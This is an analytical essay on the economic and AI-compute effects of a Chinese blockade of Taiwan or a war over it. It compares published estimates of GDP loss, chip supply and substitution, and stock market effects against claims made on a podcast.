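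The bottleneck for Chinese AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. American export controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, which will probably hold Chinese fabs at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips when they can get them.

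These comparisons are with an Nvidia still supplied by TSMC. After a cut-off, Huawei would have to beat only what Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign fabs could make. In the interview, Patel spoke of adding 200 gigawatts a year, so his 10 to 20 gigawatts would be 5 to 10% of the planned total. If Huawei stayed near 1% of Nvidia's planned output, the West would still be adding several times as much compute as China. The estimates cover different years and Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker, but the margin is wide.

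In the first year or two, however, Huawei could produce more accelerators than all Western companies combined, because they might make very few until they had moved their designs to other foundries and found somewhere to package the chips. China would still be far behind in total compute. If the world stock were 50 million H100-equivalents, America's lead over China would be about 31 million, or 35 years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Huawei would need to raise production greatly to close that gap within a decade.

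China would also lose chips it now gets from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Losing legal sales could matter more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. TSMC makes those chips too, and Washington would presumably ban their sale in a war.

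A long cut-off could still help China catch up in AI models. Most observers measure the American lead in months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese companies have stayed close behind with far less compute. If a chip shortage slowed American companies down, their rivals would have more time to copy their existing work. But Chinese companies would be short of chips too, and they would have far fewer old ones to use.

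China's best outcome might come from a negotiated end to a blockade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Beijing could use pressure on the island to win looser export controls, or even access to TSMC's and ASML's technology. It would then gain the advanced chips it cannot make itself, and Taiwan's fabs would still be running.

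## What would happen to the world economy

The first effect would be a shortage of accelerators for AI companies, but most of the damage to the wider economy would come from disrupted production of ordinary goods such as phones, cars and machinery. The most detailed published estimate comes from scenarios Bloomberg Economics released in February 2026. In these scenarios, a year-long war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce world output by 9.6% in the first year, or about $10.6 trillion. American output would fall by 6.6% and Chinese output by 11%. A year-long blockade would reduce world output by 5.3%, American output by 3.2% and Chinese output by 8.9%.

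### Chips, trade and finance

Bloomberg Economics calculates these losses through three channels. The first is chips, which five groups of industries build into their products: electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles, and other transport equipment such as aircraft. Bloomberg Economics assumes these industries produce less, then uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate the effect on other industries. For example, if carmakers build fewer cars, they buy less metal.

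The second channel is trade, where Bloomberg Economics uses tariffs to represent sanctions and export bans. In its blockade scenario, the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and tariffs between China and American allies are 25%. In its war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops, tariffs between China and the allies rise to 50%, and ports across East and South-East Asia lose capacity. The third channel is finance. Bloomberg Economics models panic as a jump in the VIX, an index of how sharply investors expect American share prices to move. The jump is two and a half times as large in a war as in a blockade.

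Much of the loss in the war figure would occur even if Taiwan made no chips, so it is a poor test of the claim about chips. The blockade figure is a better test because Bloomberg Economics attributes most of it to the loss of chips, though it also includes the effects of tariffs and a market shock.

Disruption to shipping alone might do little economic damage if ships could sail around the danger. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) models the closure of the Strait of Malacca, the Korea Strait and the waters around Taiwan together, and estimates a loss of about 0.4% of world GDP, compared with 2.8% for closing the Strait of Hormuz. The estimate excludes Taiwan's chips, which travel by air, and goods sold directly to consumers. It also assumes that the region's ports stay open, which they might not in a war.

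### The "golden screw"

Supply chain managers use the term "golden screw" for a part without which production stops. Bloomberg Economics treats chips this way, assuming that output in the industries that use them falls in line with supply. In its blockade scenario, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and production of cars and home electronics by 30%.

The model's assumption is milder than the worst case, because a factory that lacks one irreplaceable chip loses all its output, however many other chips it has. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost the world more than 15% of GDP if every chip-using industry stopped. But the assumption is also harsher than the likely outcome, because companies would probably put scarce chips into their most valuable products and look for substitutes. In the January 2024 version of the model, Bloomberg Economics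 named replacement, workarounds and inventories as a key uncertainty.

The chip-using industries account for 5.3% of the value added in the world economy, or almost $6 trillion a year. (The blockade loss is also 5.3%, by coincidence.) If these industries all cut output by 30%, the direct loss would be 0.30 × 5.3%, or 1.6% of world GDP, and if they all cut it by 60%, the loss would be 3.2%. The direct loss in the blockade scenario is between these two figures, so the remaining 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points of the 5.3% total must come from other industries, trade and finance.

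Indirect losses of that size are plausible. A carmaker typically adds less than a third of a car's value and pays suppliers for the rest, so a stopped assembly line can cost its suppliers more than it costs the carmaker. But the headline figure depends on these knock-on effects at least as much as on Taiwan's share of chipmaking. In the war scenario, the largest cut to any industry is 75%, so direct losses account for at most 4 of the 9.6 points.

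Bloomberg Economics chose a one-year duration for simplicity, and thinks a war would more plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end much sooner. But the podcast's host asked about a permanent loss. In that case the damage would continue into later years while other countries built new fabs, and a first-year figure would understate the total.

### Other estimates

According to Mickle, McKinsey's 2022 study for the US chip industry found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. The American figure is more than three times Bloomberg Economics' estimate for a blockade and well above its estimate for a war.

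The study's method is not public, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork. One clue is its statement that Taiwan "enabled" roughly $10 trillion of the world's GDP. If McKinsey counted all the output that relies on Taiwanese chips and assumed that most of it would disappear, it would get a much larger loss than a model in which output falls in proportion to chip supply. The association that sponsored the study also stood to gain from subsidies for American fabs, which Congress was then debating. But it kept the study confidential, so the study can't have been meant mainly as publicity.

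Older estimates vary just as much. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* (2024) cites a 2016 RAND study in which a severe year-long war in East Asia cost China 25 to 35% of its GDP and the United States 5 to 10%. It also cites an estimate by Rhodium Group, a research firm, that a year-long blockade would cost chip-using industries $1.6 trillion in revenue. Rhodium called that estimate conservative. It measures revenue, which is not directly comparable with GDP.

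Bloomberg Economics has also lowered its estimate of the world's loss from a war. In 2024 the estimate was 10.2%. By June 2026 it was just over 8%, as Leonard (2026) reports in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*. Germany would lose about 14%, roughly twice as much as the United States or China. That implies a loss of around 7% for China, down from an estimated 11% four months earlier.

| Estimate | Scenario | World | United States | China |
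|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Year-long blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Year-long war | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |
| Bloomberg Economics, June 2026, in Leonard | Year-long war | Over 8% | About 7% | About 7% |
| McKinsey, 2022, in Mickle | Loss of Taiwan's chips | Not given | 11% | 16% |
| RAND, 2016, in Stimson Center | Severe year-long war | Not given | 5–10% | 25–35% |

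All of them describe a serious recession or worse. They disagree too much for anyone to rely on a particular number.

### What happened in real shortages

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 shows what happens to manufacturers when they can't get parts. Carmakers cancelled orders when the pandemic began, and chipmakers sold the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When demand for cars recovered, there weren't enough chips. S&P Global Mobility, which tracks car production, estimated that the shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and another 3 million in 2022. Carmakers built about 80 million vehicles in 2021, so the loss that year was a little over a tenth of what they would otherwise have made. Annual production did not return to its 2019 level until 2023.

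This is an imperfect test of the golden screw assumption, because world chip output rose in 2021 and the problem was how the chips were distributed. Still, carmakers found many ways to limit their losses. They saved chips for their most expensive models, and General Motors sold some cars without heated seats. Tesla rewrote its software to use different microcontrollers. Several carmakers made record profits while selling fewer cars. The value of output therefore fell by less than the number of vehicles, which suggests that the proportional assumption is somewhat too pessimistic. However, recovery took more than two years even though Taiwan's fabs were running throughout.

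The dispute over Nexperia in late 2025 was more like a sudden cut-off. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips that often cost only a few cents. The Dutch government took control of it on 30 September, and on 4 October China banned exports from its Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips. On 28 October, Honda stopped production at a car plant in Mexico. China began to allow exports again in early November, and Honda's plant restarted later that month. Honda expected to lose about 110,000 vehicles, and shortages interrupted production at its plants in Japan and China around the New Year.

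The lack of a very cheap part had stopped a whole factory in under four weeks, which is consistent with Patel's argument about display drivers. But few other car plants closed completely, and the industry's total loss was small compared with annual production of about 90 million vehicles. The ban also ended too soon to show what carmakers would have done in the sixth month.

### Cars and fridges

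No published estimate for a blockade supports Patel's claim that car production would end within six months. Even with its golden screw assumption, Bloomberg Economics estimates that production would fall by 30%. That may be too much, because it bases the cut on Taiwan's share of all less-advanced chips. Bloomberg Intelligence, which analysed individual industries for the same study, estimates that Taiwan supplies only about 18% of the chips that carmakers use. It puts up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk in 2026, roughly one in seven of those the three companies sell. It expects that number to fall to about 1 million by 2030 as new fabs open in Europe and the United States.

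His claim is closer to the truth in the case of a war. Bloomberg Economics expects that a war would cut production of cars and home electronics outside China by 65%, mainly because China would stop exporting chips as well. Armies would also compete for the remaining chips, as Patel said.

The same figures apply roughly to Jon Y's fridges. A 30% cut would mean higher prices, long waits and fewer models, but most people who needed a new fridge could still buy one. Makers of simple appliances could also go back to mechanical thermostats and switches more easily than carmakers could redesign an engine controller. Phones would be much scarcer. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks that in a war, smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80% and Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales. PC makers would lose less than phone makers, 30 to 40% of their revenue, because Intel makes many of its own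 processors. Some of the most serious shortages would be in small markets, such as the pacemakers and insulin pumps that Leonard mentions.

### Substitutes and stockpiles

The main objection to the large estimates is that companies would adapt. Manufacturers could buy from other fabs, redesign products, use up their stocks and outbid buyers with less urgent needs.

Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) replies that chips, unlike oil, are hard to stockpile or substitute. A company that switches suppliers has to change its software and get the product certified again, which can take a long time. Certification matters most in cars and medical devices, where a faulty chip can kill someone. Tesla's experience suggests that a determined company can change the software within months, but Tesla writes much of its own software and most carmakers rely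 on suppliers for theirs. Substitution would also be harder after a cut-off than it was in the 2021 shortage, because every manufacturer would be trying to book capacity at the same few fabs.

Manufacturers can stockpile some chips. After an earthquake disrupted its supplies in 2011, Toyota asked its suppliers to hold two to six months of chips, which protected it early in the pandemic shortage. By September 2021 it too had to cut its planned output, by 40%. Estimates of existing stocks range from weeks to several months. Three months of stock would shorten the shortage in a year-long blockade to nine months and reduce the direct loss by about a quarter.

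Rationing could reduce the world's total loss by sending chips where they are worth most, but governments might not allow that. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. They were confident their economies would cope. Delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on American defence. European factories could then run out of chips while American ones kept working.

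A short blockade would do much less damage than a year-long one, though more than in proportion to its length. Because fabs restart slowly, a two-month blockade might deprive the world of six months of Taiwanese chips. In that case, halving the 5.3% estimate gives a loss of about 2.6% of a year's output. Stockpiles would cover part of that, and tariffs might not last as long as the shortage, so a loss of 1 to 2% seems a reasonable guess. That would be a sharp slowdown for most countries and a recession for some.

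### The stock market and AI investment

Patel's prediction of a stock market crash on day one is reasonable, but Bloomberg Economics puts the largest technology companies at a little more than 30% of the S&P 500, not the 60 to 75% he gave. If those companies lost half their value and no other shares moved, the index would fall by about 15%, compared with 30% or more on Patel's figure. Other companies' shares would fall too, since many of those companies also need chips.

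A crash hurts the economy partly because people feel poorer and spend less. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, gives a rough calculation in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*. If share prices fell from 40 times company earnings to 30, households would lose about $10 trillion. They typically cut spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of lost share wealth, so spending would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP.

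The AI boom adds less to American output than its size suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without it. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, but it has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because Furman assumes that about three-quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports, which don't count towards GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) also finds that AI-related imports subtract about as much from measured growth as AI-related investment adds.

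Losing Taiwan's accelerators would greatly reduce both investment and imports. The direct loss to American GDP would come mainly from unfinished data centres. Furman finds that if the AI boom ended and the gains in AI share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which he calls "nothing resembling a recession".

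Other analysts think the economy depends more heavily on AI. Fortune (2026) quoted an estimate that AI investment and gains in technology shares accounted for about a third of American growth in late 2025. Furman also warns that his result comes from a single model. A model that treats a crash as a boom in reverse may leave out the effects of failing lenders and panicked investors, and Bloomberg Economics says the financial shock could be larger than it assumed. Still, on present evidence, most of the damage would come from factories that could not get chips, and the end of the AI boom would be one of the smaller parts.

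### Are chips a reason to defend Taiwan?

In *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), Lyle Goldstein argues that protecting TSMC's plants can't justify a war with a nuclear-armed China, though some people conclude from such estimates that the United States should be ready to fight for them. He worries that TSMC's investment in Arizona will give Washington a stake in defending Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost the United States about twice as much as a blockade in the first year, and the fighting could destroy the fabs, which gives his argument some support. The usual reply is that a credible threat to fight may prevent both a war and a blockade. Pham and Scholten, in *The Chain of Peace* (2026), place more weight on the supply chain as a deterrent. TSMC can't run its most advanced lines without Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, so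 China would gain little by capturing those lines. That would discourage an invasion aimed at the fabs, but it would matter much less to a Chinese government that wanted the island for other reasons.
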